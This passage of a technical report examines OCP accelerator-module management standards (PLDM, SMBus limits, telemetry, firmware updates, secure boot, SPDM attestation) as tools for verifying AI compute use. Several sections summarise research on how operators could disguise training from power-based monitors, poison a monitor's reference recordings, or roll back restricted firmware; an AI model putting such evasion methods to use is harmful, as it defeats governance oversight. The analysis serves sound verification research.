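| Firmware update (Type 5) | Query firmware versions and send new firmware |
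| File transfer | Retrieve logs and debugging data |

FRU stands for "field-replaceable unit", a part that a technician can swap. File transfer is the newest of the five. Version 0.5 of the Management Interfaces listed it as a future direction, and DMTF published the first edition of the file transfer specification in August 2024.

PLDM's main advantage for a multi-vendor system is that each module supplies descriptor records that list its sensors, the part each one belongs to and the unit it measures in. In one example in version 0.5, temperature sensor 10 is on GPU 1 and temperature sensor 20 is on the chip that links the GPUs. The controller reads these records first so that it can interpret a reading from sensor 10. Another vendor could use number 73 for the same purpose, and the controller would need no new code.

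This works only if vendors describe similar hardware in similar ways. DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* (2023) offers a common model for accelerator cards, but it is not binding.

Type 2 messages can change settings as well as read them. For PCIe cards that support a power limit, version 0.5 requires that the BMC be able to set a limit for the whole card through PLDM. Separate limits for each GPU are optional. There is therefore a standard message for setting an accelerator's power limit out-of-band, but an OAM doesn't have to accept this message to comply with the r2.0 v0.75 draft, which only recommends an in-band tool.

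### Messages that vendors define themselves

PLDM doesn't cover everything a vendor might want to report. For the rest, the Open Compute Project's version 0.5 document offers a reference format for vendor-defined messages over MCTP. The document aims to move data into the standard PLDM types as quickly as possible but calls a vendor-specific route "unavoidable".

In a request, eight bytes come before the vendor's data:

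| Bytes | Content | Who sets the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MCTP message type, always the code for "vendor-defined" | DMTF |
| 2 | Vendor's registered number | Industry registry |
| 1 | Request or event flags, and a number to match replies | OCP |
| 1 | OCP marker and format version | OCP |
| 2 | Message type | Vendor |
| 1 | Length of the data | OCP |

The format also has common error codes, including one for a command that the device doesn't support. Any BMC can recognize a message in this format, identify its vendor, match a reply to its request and detect a failure. Without the common format, these tasks would also need separate code for each vendor.

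The vendor still decides what the message means. Two companies could use message type 5 for unrelated purposes, and a BMC without the vendor's documentation could deliver the data but not interpret it. The format also gives vendors an easy, accepted way to leave a function outside PLDM. A governance check in a vendor-defined message would need a separate implementation for each company, unless the companies also agreed on the content.

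BMC software already combines OCP's common format with vendor-specific definitions. OpenBMC, an open-source project that many server makers use as the basis for their BMC software, includes code, with lines dating from April 2025, that wraps a device-identification request in OCP's common header. The same code lists properties including "NVLINK_PEER_TYPE", named after Nvidia's link between GPUs. Google hosts the same definitions in its BMC repository. Some of the other properties, such as power limits and a rack's identifier, would make sense for any vendor's accelerator, but another vendor could use different numbers for them.

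Version 0.5 is also inconsistent about message formats. Its explanation of the request format correctly pairs the flag values with requests and responses, but a list in the explanation of the response format reverses them. The length field is one byte in the first explanation and two bytes in the second. These are ordinary flaws in a draft, and later versions may have fixed them, but they show how two vendors can both claim to follow a specification and still build products that can't communicate with each other.

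### How much data the SMBus port can carry

The SMBus port is the only message bus required for routine management, so its speed limits what a universal check could do. In OCP's r2.0 v0.75 draft, support for a 1 MHz clock is "preferred" but not required.

SMBus sends one bit per clock cycle. A byte takes nine cycles, eight for its bits and one for the receiver's acknowledgement. At 1 MHz, the bus can therefore move about 111,000 bytes a second (1,000,000 ÷ 9).

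Some of those bytes are overhead. An MCTP packet on SMBus normally holds up to 64 bytes of message, and a full one occupies 73 bytes of bus traffic:

- 4 bytes for SMBus addressing, a command code and the length
- 4 bytes for the MCTP header
- 64 bytes of message
- 1 byte for error checking

The usable rate is at most 111,111 × 64 ÷ 73 bytes a second, or about 97 kB/s. The actual rate is lower because each side spends time waiting for the other, and because the headers of PLDM or vendor-defined messages take up some of the 64 bytes.

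The rate falls in proportion to the clock speed. The draft names SMBus 2.0 for the port, and that version runs at up to only 100 kHz, so a module could comply at a tenth of the preferred speed.

| Clock | Usable rate | Time for 10 MB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 97 kB/s | 1.7 minutes | 12 days |
| 400 kHz | 39 kB/s | 4.3 minutes | 30 days |
| 100 kHz | 9.7 kB/s | 17 minutes | 119 days |

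A temperature reading is much smaller, at roughly 40 bytes for the request and response together, and takes about 0.4 milliseconds at 1 MHz. If eight modules shared one bus and each had 50 sensors, reading them all would take about 0.14 seconds plus waiting time. At 100 kHz it would take 1.4 seconds, which is too slow for the one-second interval that version 0.5 sets for sensors on PCIe cards. This is a reason to give each module its own bus.

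The port is fast enough to carry a serial number, a firmware version or a signed report of a few kilobytes. It is far too slow to copy out an accelerator's memory, which exceeds 100 GB on current accelerators. A verifier could use it to request small amounts of information about a chip, but not to inspect in detail the AI model that the chip is training. The low speed might make the port easier for owners to accept, since it would also make it hard to steal a model that way.

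MCTP can run over faster links than SMBus. By September 2024, DMTF had published specifications for running it over I3C and USB as well as SMBus and PCIe, but the OAM draft lists only SMBus and, optionally, PCIe for MCTP.

### Testing whether products conform

A standard interface helps only if products implement it in the same way, so the five-company working group wrote a Redfish interoperability profile. This file lists the records and fields for a UBB and can mark each one as required, recommended or optional. Version 1.0.0 covers 24 kinds of record, including those for chassis, processors, sensors, firmware inventory and certificates. Sathappan and colleagues describe this version as the baseline that large cloud companies require from every GPU vendor.

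Because software can read the file, the Redfish Interoperability Validator can connect to a UBB controller, retrieve its records and compare them with the profile. A vendor can run the validator before shipping a product, and a cloud company can run it on delivery. It is part of a larger set of tests called the Compliance Tool for Accelerator Manageability (CTAM). Microsoft announced a common tool for acceptance testing in 2023, when the effort began.

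The presenters say the group found it difficult to collect all the fields and agree on which to make mandatory, and to define use cases without making the profile too complicated. They give no test results for any product, so the presentation is evidence that a shared test exists, but not that AMD's or Nvidia's boards pass it.

Passing the profile would show that a UBB controller has the required records in the expected form. It would not show that every OAM on the board supports the same PLDM functions, because the profile applies to the Redfish side. It also would not show that the values are true, since a controller that returned a made-up serial number in the right field would presumably still pass.

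## What does the telemetry show about an accelerator and its work?

Telemetry is the data a device reports about its own state. An OAM's standard telemetry covers heat, power, faults and identity. It includes almost nothing about what the accelerator is computing, so a verifier would have to infer that from readings meant for cooling and repair.

### Required and optional readings

Two documents set the minimum telemetry. The Open Compute Project's March 2023 draft, OAM r2.0 v0.75, applies to the modules. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, version 0.5, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, lists sensors for PCIe cards.

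| Reading | OAM r2.0 v0.75 | Version 0.5, PCIe cards |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Module reports chip and memory temperature | Required if the hardware has the sensor |
| Voltage, current, power | "Crucial" to have over the sideband, but the sensor list is missing | Power and voltage-regulator sensors required if the hardware has them |
| Health | Listed under error reporting | Required if the hardware has the sensor |
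| Memory, host-bus and link errors | Listed under error reporting | No separate sensors, but health sensors for the link and PCIe parts |
| Utilization, memory traffic, link traffic | Not listed | Not required |
| Operations performed, type of workload | Not listed | Not listed |

The draft's requirements are weaker than the table might suggest. In its sensor section, the cross-reference to the list of sensors is broken, so readers can't tell from the draft which electrical sensors a compliant module must have. The final r2.0 v1.0 text may include the list. The draft also lists the error events to report but doesn't mark each one as required or optional.

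The draft recommends that voltage, current and power readings be accurate to within 2%, which is 15 W on a 750 W module, and temperature readings to within 3 °C. The temperature sensors should always report the hottest point in the chip or memory, which helps prevent damage but is a poor measure of how busy the whole chip is.

Version 0.5 for PCIe cards sets a monitoring interval of one second, but the OAM draft sets no equivalent. Some events are far too short for monitoring under either document to capture. In one example in the OAM draft, a module may draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds.

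OAM sensors need main power (S0), so a log of their readings has a gap whenever the server is off. A verifier would need other evidence to tell whether the module was off or somebody withheld its readings.

The inventory record is more useful for identifying hardware. The draft lists 19 fields:

- manufacturer, product name, manufacturing date, part number and serial number
- an ID for the replaceable unit, its version and the owner's asset tag
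- firmware version and the OAM specification version
- input power mode, rated power and link speed
- six custom fields

The draft doesn't mark individual fields as mandatory. The serial number presumably identifies the replaceable module rather than the chip soldered to it, so it would not follow a chip moved to another board. The specification version would show which edition of the standard a module is declared to follow. The six custom fields have no defined content, so a verifier could not assume that field 3 means the same thing on two makes of module, though vendors could agree to put governance data there.

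For PCIe cards, version 0.5 is stricter about some of these fields. It requires valid serial and part numbers for both the board and the product but leaves the manufacturing date optional.

The draft also requires the system to be able to read the "training status" of memory and links. "Training" here means the calibration that the two ends of a connection run before they exchange data, not the training of an AI model.

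Neither text defines a field that counts operations or identifies a workload. The nearest substitutes would be utilization (the share of time a chip is busy) and memory and link traffic. Version 0.5 describes performance counters, with readings every few seconds, as a "future direction". Its diagram of a UBB controller's Redfish records includes metrics for processors and memory but doesn't list their contents. Vendors can offer such data, but a verifier can't count on every compliant board providing it.

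### Inferring the workload from physical signals

Training a model and running a finished one (inference) put different demands on a chip. Training repeatedly runs a forward pass to produce an output, a backward pass to calculate how to correct the model, and an optimizer update to change the model's weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

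Researchers sampled nine signals once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The signals were chip and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. A classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. If that rate applies to each 30-second window, a chip that ran only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to combine many windows before acting.

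Rahman and Tajdari then tried to hide training using 20 types of disguise, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. In the hardest case, the evader had a copy of the classifier and switched from training to other work whenever the copy began to flag the activity as training. Tactics of this kind evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught 43–87% of those that were not in its training data. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. Rahman and Tajdari partly attribute this to traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, but none of the nine signals measures that traffic, so any effect on detection must have been indirect.

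A current probe on the power cables can measure an accelerator's power use without relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 NVL and took 10 million samples a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because power dips briefly while the chip waits for memory.

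The detector caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises it had not seen before. The fourth disguise mixed long stretches of inference with short updates to a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation). It reduced detection to 48–88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

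Both of these classifiers learned from labeled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used recordings of only the operator's declared work as a reference and flagged anything that looked different. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 NVL, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including training under five kinds of disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is the best result against disguises, but it comes from a single small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

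The monitor also depends on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and raised no extra alarms that would have exposed the problem. An operator who can influence these recordings can therefore defeat the check before monitoring begins.

A slower meter may be enough for large training runs. The chips in such a run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate, in simulations of a whole data center. The meter had to sample at least twice a second. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid up to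 73% of the windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93–267% more computing to train a model equally well. Because the method detects a regular cycle, other programs with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) measures how long computations and memory accesses take, for cases where nobody can trust the host or the accelerator. The timings revealed patterns of use, but the measurements run on the accelerator itself and don't use its management port.

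The table compares the signals used in the training-detection studies with those in the two OCP texts.

| Study | Hardware | Signals and rate | Available from the standard telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models | Nine readings, once a second | Only power and temperature |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One Nvidia H200 NVL | Supply current, 10 million samples a second | No |
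| Kimpson | One Nvidia H200 NVL | Supply current, 200,000 samples a second | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | Facility power, at least twice a second | Power, but not at a guaranteed rate |

None of these four studies used OAM hardware or collected data through a BMC. Rahman and Tajdari read their signals in-band, through Nvidia's management library. The two current-probe experiments bypassed the server's management system. The four studies therefore show what accuracy is possible with good signals, but not what accuracy a verifier would get from an AMD or Intel module over the sideband.

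The sampling rate is a serious obstacle for the current-probe methods. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz, and capturing that whole range takes at least 40,000 samples a second. Each reading over the SMBus port takes about 0.4 milliseconds, even at 1 MHz, so the port can carry only about 2,500 readings a second with no other traffic.

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle, so the one-second interval in version 0.5 is too slow to follow a cycle that repeats every second. The same port could easily carry two readings a second. Requiring modules to refresh their power readings several times a second would be a modest addition to the standards, and probably the easiest way to make this telemetry useful for detecting training. Somebody would still have to test the method on real OAMs.

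### From 90 days of power readings to a number of operations

A verifier might care more about the amount of work than the type. Every operation uses energy, so power readings should allow a rough estimate of how many operations a chip performed. The example below tries to make this estimate for one AMD MI300X, an OAM with a maximum board power of 750 W according to AMD's data sheet.

Suppose the verifier has one reading per second for 90 days, and the readings average 600 W.

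1. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. At 600 W, the module used about 4.67 billion joules, or 1,296 kWh.
2. AMD (2024) lists a peak of 1,307.4 trillion operations a second for FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Dividing 750 W by this rate gives 0.57 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).
3. Dividing the energy used by the energy per operation gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

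The answer depends heavily on the number format, which the power readings don't show. The peak rate in FP8, an 8-bit format, is twice that in FP16. Sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero in a fixed pattern, doubles the FP8 rate again, to 5.2 quadrillion operations a second, according to AMD's product brief.

| Format | Energy per operation at peak | Estimate at 600 W | Maximum at full speed for 90 days |
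|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.57 pJ | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| FP8 | 0.29 pJ | 1.6 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²² |
| FP8 with sparsity | 0.14 pJ | 3.2 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² |

The choice of format changes the estimate by a factor of four, so a cautious verifier would have to use the bottom row. The sparse figure also includes multiplications that the chip skipped, and a rule would have to specify whether those count. A US reporting rule in force from October 2023 to January 2025 had a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 9,800 MI300X modules at the FP16 peak, but about 2,500 at the sparse FP8 peak.

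Even within one format, the estimates at 600 W are not true upper limits, because they assume that the chip draws 750 W at its peak rate and that power falls in proportion to speed. AMD's figures establish neither assumption. A chip that reached its peak rate at 600 W would have done 25% more operations than the table's estimate. Only the last column is a firm ceiling, calculated from AMD's published speed and the length of the period. The power readings lower that ceiling only for time when they show that the module could not have been working.

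The estimate can also be much too high. Real programs rarely reach the published peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory or for each other. Part of the 600 W goes to leakage, memory and other overhead. A verifier who wants an upper estimate can't safely subtract this overhead without knowing its minimum.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. It ranged from 0.786 pJ for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding values. Within FP16 alone, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers being multiplied and their place in memory. With no declared work running, the chip drew between 63 and 96 W. The 2% error in an OAM's power sensor is small compared with this variation, so a better sensor would barely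 improve an estimate of the chip's work.

They then calculated how much work an operator could hide behind a declared FP16 workload. The operator runs the declared work with as little energy as possible and spends the energy saved on undeclared 8-bit work. More declared work allows more energy to be saved but leaves less free time on the chip, so the operator could hide the most when the declared work filled 42% of the chip's capacity. In that case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times all the FP16 work the chip could do over the period.

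That figure assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, which might not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. If that fraction held for the MI300X, which they did not test, one module could hide about 4 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, or half the FP16 estimate in the example.

The limit fell to 0.059 under the assumption that the verifier could do much more than read a meter, including rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions. Power readings can therefore support a check on declared work, but the OAM telemetry provides only the readings. The verifier would have to get the declaration and the means to rerun the work elsewhere.

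## How is accelerator firmware updated, and who decides what may run?

An operator can replace the firmware on an OAM through the host's operating system or out-of-band through a management controller. Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification* r2.0 v0.75, the draft of March 2023, requires both routes. The out-of-band route uses PLDM over MCTP. Both routes deliver a file to the chip, but whether the chip runs it depends on a signature that neither route can supply.

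### In-band and out-of-band updates

AMD's amdfwflash tool for its Instinct accelerators is an example of the in-band route. To update an MI200 series accelerator, an administrator prepares the server for maintenance and then runs amdfwflash on it (AMD, 2025). The tool can install a newer firmware version or go back to an older one.

PLDM firmware update replaces vendors' separate tools with one set of messages. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for Firmware Update Specification* (2023), version 1.3.0, assigns firmware delivery to an "update agent", which typically runs in a management controller. The operator's software does not have to support PLDM, because it can send the new firmware to the BMC through Redfish.

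If the UBB has its own controller, the file passes through it on the way to the modules. Blocker and colleagues require Redfish at that controller, and the OAM draft requires PLDM at the module. The server's BMC would therefore send the file to the UBB controller over Redfish, and the controller would act as the update agent for the modules. If the board has no controller, the server's BMC would have to be the update agent.

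OCP also has a specification for GPU firmware updates, which Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* lists among the first subjects of the five-company effort. Sampath (2024), in *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards*, cites version 0.7 of the resulting specification, and no later version appears to be public. According to Sampath, it puts an accelerator management controller (another name for the UBB controller) in charge of updates and calls for checks before and after new firmware takes effect.

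A separate draft, listed on the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management/SpecsAndDesigns* page, is meant to set update requirements for all OCP-compliant platforms and devices. PLDM is a firmer basis for a rule than either text, because DMTF has published it as a finished standard.

### A PLDM update, state by state

The operator starts with a package containing one or more firmware images and a header that describes them. The header lists the device types the package is for, and the controller compares this list with the identifiers each module reports. These identifiers, such as PCI vendor and device numbers, specify a model rather than an individual chip. A restriction meant only for chips sold to one buyer would need another way to identify them, such as a list of serial numbers inside the firmware itself.

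The update then takes the module through seven states:

1. The module waits in IDLE until the controller sends an update request. It can agree, or reply that it is unable to start.
2. In LEARN COMPONENTS, the controller sends a table with the identifier, type and version of each image in the package.
3. In READY XFER, the module waits for the controller to name the first image to transfer. It can turn down an image that it doesn't support.
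4. In DOWNLOAD, the module requests the image piece by piece, stating the position and length of each piece. A request must cover at least 32 bytes and stay within a maximum that the controller set at the start.
5. In VERIFY, the module checks the complete image.
6. In APPLY, it writes the image to permanent storage. It then returns to READY XFER for the next image.
7. When every image is in storage, the controller sends an activation command. In ACTIVATE, the module either switches to the new firmware at once or prepares to use it after a reset, reboot or power cycle. It then returns to IDLE.

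The module requests the firmware image in pieces, so it can download at a pace it can handle and request a damaged piece again. An update starts only when the controller requests it, and the controller can cancel at any time, although a module that has begun to apply or activate an image finishes that operation first. If the controller stops responding, the module leaves update mode after one to two minutes.

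A module can therefore store new firmware while still running the old version. An operator could install a required version, postpone the restart that activates it, and truthfully report that the module contains it. PLDM lets the module report its running and pending versions separately, and a governance check would have to use the running version.

DMTF's standard requires the device to authenticate new firmware but lets the manufacturer define the methods. It only recommends a signature in each image, and the device determines how thorough the check in the VERIFY state is. The package's checksums can't replace this authentication, because anyone who alters a package can calculate new ones. Two vendors' modules can therefore go through the same seven states but apply quite different tests in VERIFY.

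Some devices write each piece of a firmware image to its final location as it downloads, before they have verified the whole image. On these devices, a bad image may already have replaced the good one when verification fails, so the check at the next startup has to stop it from running.

### Secure boot in the OAM draft

Secure boot makes that check at start-up. The chip first runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the next piece of firmware against a public key, also in permanent storage, and that piece can check later pieces the same way. The permanent program and key form the root of trust.

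The draft sets out the requirements in section 11.8, in wording of varying strength:

| Feature | What the draft asks for | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot as a whole | The device supports it | "Should" in 11.4, "must" in 11.8.1 |
| Root of trust | Permanent storage for the root key, such as memory that can be written only once | "Required" |
| Start-up program | No changes to it in production devices | "Not permitted" |
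| Signature check | The start-up program verifies the firmware at every start | "Should" |
| Protection after the check | An attacker cannot swap the image between the check and its execution | "Should" |
| Rollback protection | A security version number in permanent memory | "Must" |
| Key revocation | The device can stop trusting an intermediate signing key | "Must" |
| Change of ownership | The device can revoke the ownership key or replace the ownership certificate | "Should" |
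| Recovery | The module can restore corrupted firmware | "Must" |
| Second stored image | The module keeps an earlier version known to work | "Should" |

The draft is inconsistent about whether secure boot is mandatory. Section 11.4, on firmware updates, says a module "should" support it, which is a recommendation, while Section 11.8.1 says the device "must" support it. The stricter wording is probably intended, since 11.4 refers readers to 11.8.1 for the detailed requirements, but a supplier without secure boot could still cite 11.4.

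Even under the stricter reading, checking the signature at every start is recommended ("should") rather than required. A supplier could argue that a chip complies if it checks signatures during updates but skips the check on some restarts. On those restarts, the chip could run firmware that an attacker had written directly to its storage, bypassing the update process. The final r2.0 v1.0 text may have settled both points. A rule that depended on secure boot would do better to spell out the check than to require "compliance with OAM 2.0".

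### Who decides what runs

The draft does not specify who holds the private signing key, but for accelerator firmware it is normally the chip maker. An operator with full control of the host, the BMC and the UBB controller can deliver any file to the module, but a chip with working secure boot will not run it without a valid signature. A regulator, server maker or BMC vendor that wants to add a restriction faces the same limit.

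A regulator that wants deployed accelerators to run new firmware containing an agreed limit needs the cooperation of both the chip maker and the operator, or the legal power to compel it. The maker has to write the firmware, or at least agree to sign it, and the operator then has to install and activate it. Nothing in the PLDM standard or the OAM draft lets a maker push firmware onto a chip against its owner's wishes, because the update agent starts every PLDM update and the operator normally controls the machine that runs the agent.

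Operators have some reason to install new releases. AMD recommends the latest firmware in a guide that covers models from the MI50 to the MI350, because each release includes the fixes from earlier ones. If a maker put the limit into an ordinary release, an operator that refused it would also give up every later fix. That might persuade a company that just finds updates inconvenient, but probably not a buyer that wanted the chips for a prohibited use.

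A regulator could instead order the maker to stop signing firmware without the limit. This would do little about chips already in use, because the draft's requirements don't include an expiry date for signatures. A chip accepts any image the maker has already signed until the chip revokes the key used to sign it or raises its minimum security version.

Makers usually sign firmware with an intermediate key approved by the root key, so that the root key can stay in safer storage. Anyone who steals the intermediate key can sign firmware that removes the limit, and chips will accept it. The draft requires the device to be able to revoke such a key. This works well when the thief is attacking the owner, but it is less effective when the owner is using the stolen key, because the revocation presumably has to reach the chip through an update that the owner installs. The draft doesn't require a way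 to revoke the root key, and if that key were stolen, makers probably couldn't fix the problem on chips already sold.

The draft's provision on ownership refers to an "ownership key" but does not define what its holder may do. It cites SPDM, a standard for device identity, which suggests that the key shows who owns the module and is not used to approve firmware. If a product did let a new owner approve firmware with the owner's own key, that owner could also remove a restriction. Anyone relying on the maker's signature would have to rule this out for each product.

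### Keeping an update in place

An operator that has installed restricted firmware might later try to return to an earlier version. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this, though it was originally designed to stop attackers from reinstalling old versions with known security flaws. Each image has a security version number (called a security revision in PLDM), which is separate from its ordinary version number. The chip stores the lowest security version number it will accept.

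Suppose firmware version A has security revision 4 and lacks the limit, and version B adds it. If B also has revision 4, the operator can reinstall A at any time, and AMD's tool, for example, offers rollback as a normal function. If B has revision 5 and the chip has raised its minimum to 5, the chip rejects A. According to DMTF, it does so even when the controller requests a forced update.

Comparing ordinary version numbers would not give the same protection. AMD's *PLDM IFWI Update* describes PLDM updates on the company's Alveo cards, which are not OAMs, as always "forced", meaning the card replaces every component in the package without checking whether the new version is older.

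Under PLDM, the chip typically raises its minimum during the update, but if the device supports a delay, the controller can postpone this and send a separate command later. Operators can use the delay to test a release while they can still go back to the previous one. An unwilling operator could use it to run B during an inspection and reinstall A afterwards. The maker could prevent this by not supporting the delay on chips subject to the rule.

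DMTF's change log lists "security features" as additions in version 1.2.0, dated September 2022, and the delay command was probably one of them. The OAM draft links to version 1.0.0, so a compliant module might lack the command and handle the number in its own way.

Raising the minimum revision is also permanent. If B turned out to have a serious fault, or the regulator later dropped the limit, the operator could not return to A, and the maker would have to release a new image with revision 5 or higher. Operators would therefore have good reason to test a release carefully before accepting it, and a regulator would have to allow time for that.

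None of this affects a chip if its operator never installs B. Rollback protection is therefore more useful for chips that leave the factory with the limit in place and the minimum set to 5 than for chips already in the field.

Recovery mode could return a module to firmware A after an update to B. The draft recommends that a module keep two images, one of them a recovery image containing the previous version known to work. Just after the update, that may well be A. The baseboard could then start the module in recovery mode, using the FW_RECOVERY# line if the module has one. The draft calls for signature checks on all changeable code, which A would pass, but it does not state that the recovery image must also meet the current security minimum.

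If the chip does apply the minimum to its recovery image, the operator can't use A, but the module loses its fallback. If B then became corrupted, a controller would have to load a new image over the sideband, which the draft also recommends supporting. To keep both the limit and the fallback, the maker's update would have to replace both stored images.

### How long an update takes

The SMBus port carries at most about 97 kB/s at a clock speed of 1 MHz. Assume a firmware image of 32 MB, or 32 million bytes. The transfer takes 32,000,000 ÷ 97,000, or about 330 seconds. That is 5.5 minutes for one module and 44 minutes for eight modules in sequence. Slower clocks lengthen it in proportion:

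| SMBus clock | One module | Eight in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 5.5 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 400 kHz | 14 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 100 kHz | 55 minutes | 7.3 hours |

The middle row may be closer to ordinary practice, since Sampath says SMBus runs at 400 kbit/s or slower in data-center machines, where the wires are long. He estimates that PLDM and MCTP together add about 15% to the data when the device requests 4 kB at a time. The 97 kB/s figure already includes nearly all of this overhead.

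Small requests would make the transfer much slower. The module needs about 7,800 requests to fetch the whole image at 4,096 bytes each, but a million at the 32-byte minimum. At that size, a wait of just one millisecond per request would add 17 minutes.

DMTF allows a controller to update several devices at the same time. If each module has its own bus, all eight could finish in about the time that one takes, but modules on a shared bus would have to share its bandwidth. The figures leave out verification, writing to storage and the restart. DMTF also permits a device to stop its normal work during an update, so an operator would probably schedule the update between jobs. For a change that might happen a few times a year, even the slowest time in the table is only an inconvenience.

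The transfer time would matter far more in the design that Sampath proposes, where devices need no stored firmware and receive it at every start. At power-on, a trusted controller sends each device a small first image, uses PLDM to load the rest into the device's memory, and then requests evidence of what the device is running. An old version could not remain on the chip, but an operator in charge of the controller could still send one unless rollback protection blocked it.

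To keep the delay short, Sampath proposes sending only the first image over SMBus, where 200 kB takes about four seconds, and the rest over I3C, USB or PCIe. The proposal needs changes to both the PLDM standard and OCP's recovery specification, and the OAM draft does not include it.

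## How can an accelerator prove its identity and its firmware?

The serial number and firmware version that a controller reads over PLDM are unsigned. In attestation, the accelerator signs evidence of its identity and firmware, so anyone with the right public key can check that evidence, no matter how many computers handled the message. Secure boot restricts which firmware can run, while attestation lets another party check which firmware ran.

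DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, defines the standard messages for proving a device's identity and firmware. The OCP texts on accelerators call for older versions, from 1.1 upward.

### One exchange, message by message

In SPDM, a requester starts each step and a responder replies. On an accelerator board, the requester is usually a management controller and the responder is the accelerator. SPDM messages travel in MCTP packets, as PLDM messages do.

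| Request | What the accelerator returns | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The SPDM versions, functions and algorithms it supports | Nothing yet, because these replies have no signature |
| GET_DIGESTS | A hash (a short fingerprint) of each certificate chain it stores | Nothing yet, but a requester that has already checked the same chain can skip the next step |
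| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain | The maker endorsed a chip with this public key |
| CHALLENGE, with a random number | A signature over the random number and the earlier messages | The responder has the matching private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS, with a new random number | Signed hashes of firmware and security settings | The chip with that key reports this firmware |

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) describes a chain with three main links. The maker's certificate authority signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. The identity key signs a certificate for a separate attestation key, which signs the evidence.

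Certificates are public, so an impostor can present a copy of a genuine chip's certificate chain, but it can't sign the challenge's random number without the chip's private key. Replaying an old reply also fails, because the random number is different each time. The signature also covers the earlier messages, so the requester can detect whether a device in the middle altered the negotiation, for instance to force a weaker algorithm.

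SPDM makes the challenge optional, and a signed measurement reply also proves that the device holds the key. Version 1.1 of the attestation specification still requires the challenge.

The exchange involves little data. With illustrative sizes of 4 kB for the certificate chain and 1 kB for the measurements, the transfer takes about 0.05 seconds on a 1 MHz SMBus port and 0.5 seconds at 100 kHz. The chip also needs time to compute the signatures.

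### What the verifier must already have

The verifier first needs the public root key of each maker's certificate authority. It should get this key from the maker, because an owner who could substitute a different root could pass off software as a genuine chip. SPDM standardizes the messages across vendors, but AMD and Intel would still have separate roots.

A valid chain shows who made the chip but not who bought it. To connect the chip to an export license, the verifier would need a register that matches identity keys to sales. The Open Compute Project describes the identity key as a "trustworthy serial number". Its attestation specification requires this key to be immutable, but also says that on some devices the key changes if the chip's internal secret or first piece of changeable firmware changes. A register would have to account for these key changes, or an ordinary update could make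 a licensed accelerator look unknown.

The origin of the key also matters. A chip can generate its own secret, or the factory can generate one and inject it. Injection is faster, but anyone who kept a copy of the secret could imitate the chip. The specification recommends that chips generate their own secrets and requires the manufacturer to report which method it used. A regulator could reasonably ask for that report before relying on a product's certificates.

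To check the firmware, the verifier needs reference measurements, which are hashes of known firmware versions. A match shows that the chip measured exactly the same file, but not what the file does. A verifier looking for a version that enforces some limit would have to rely on the maker's description or have an expert examine the firmware.

Measurements build up in layers during start-up. Read-only code hashes the first changeable firmware before running it, and that firmware hashes the next piece. A chip may combine several measurements in one register by this rule:

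new value = Hash(old value, new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the chip loads a firmware file with hash A, then one with hash B. The final value is Hash(Hash(0, A), B). Changing either file or their order gives a different value, and later code can't restore the expected one without a reset. The verifier therefore needs either the expected value for every permitted combination or a log of the individual measurements, from which it can recalculate the final value.

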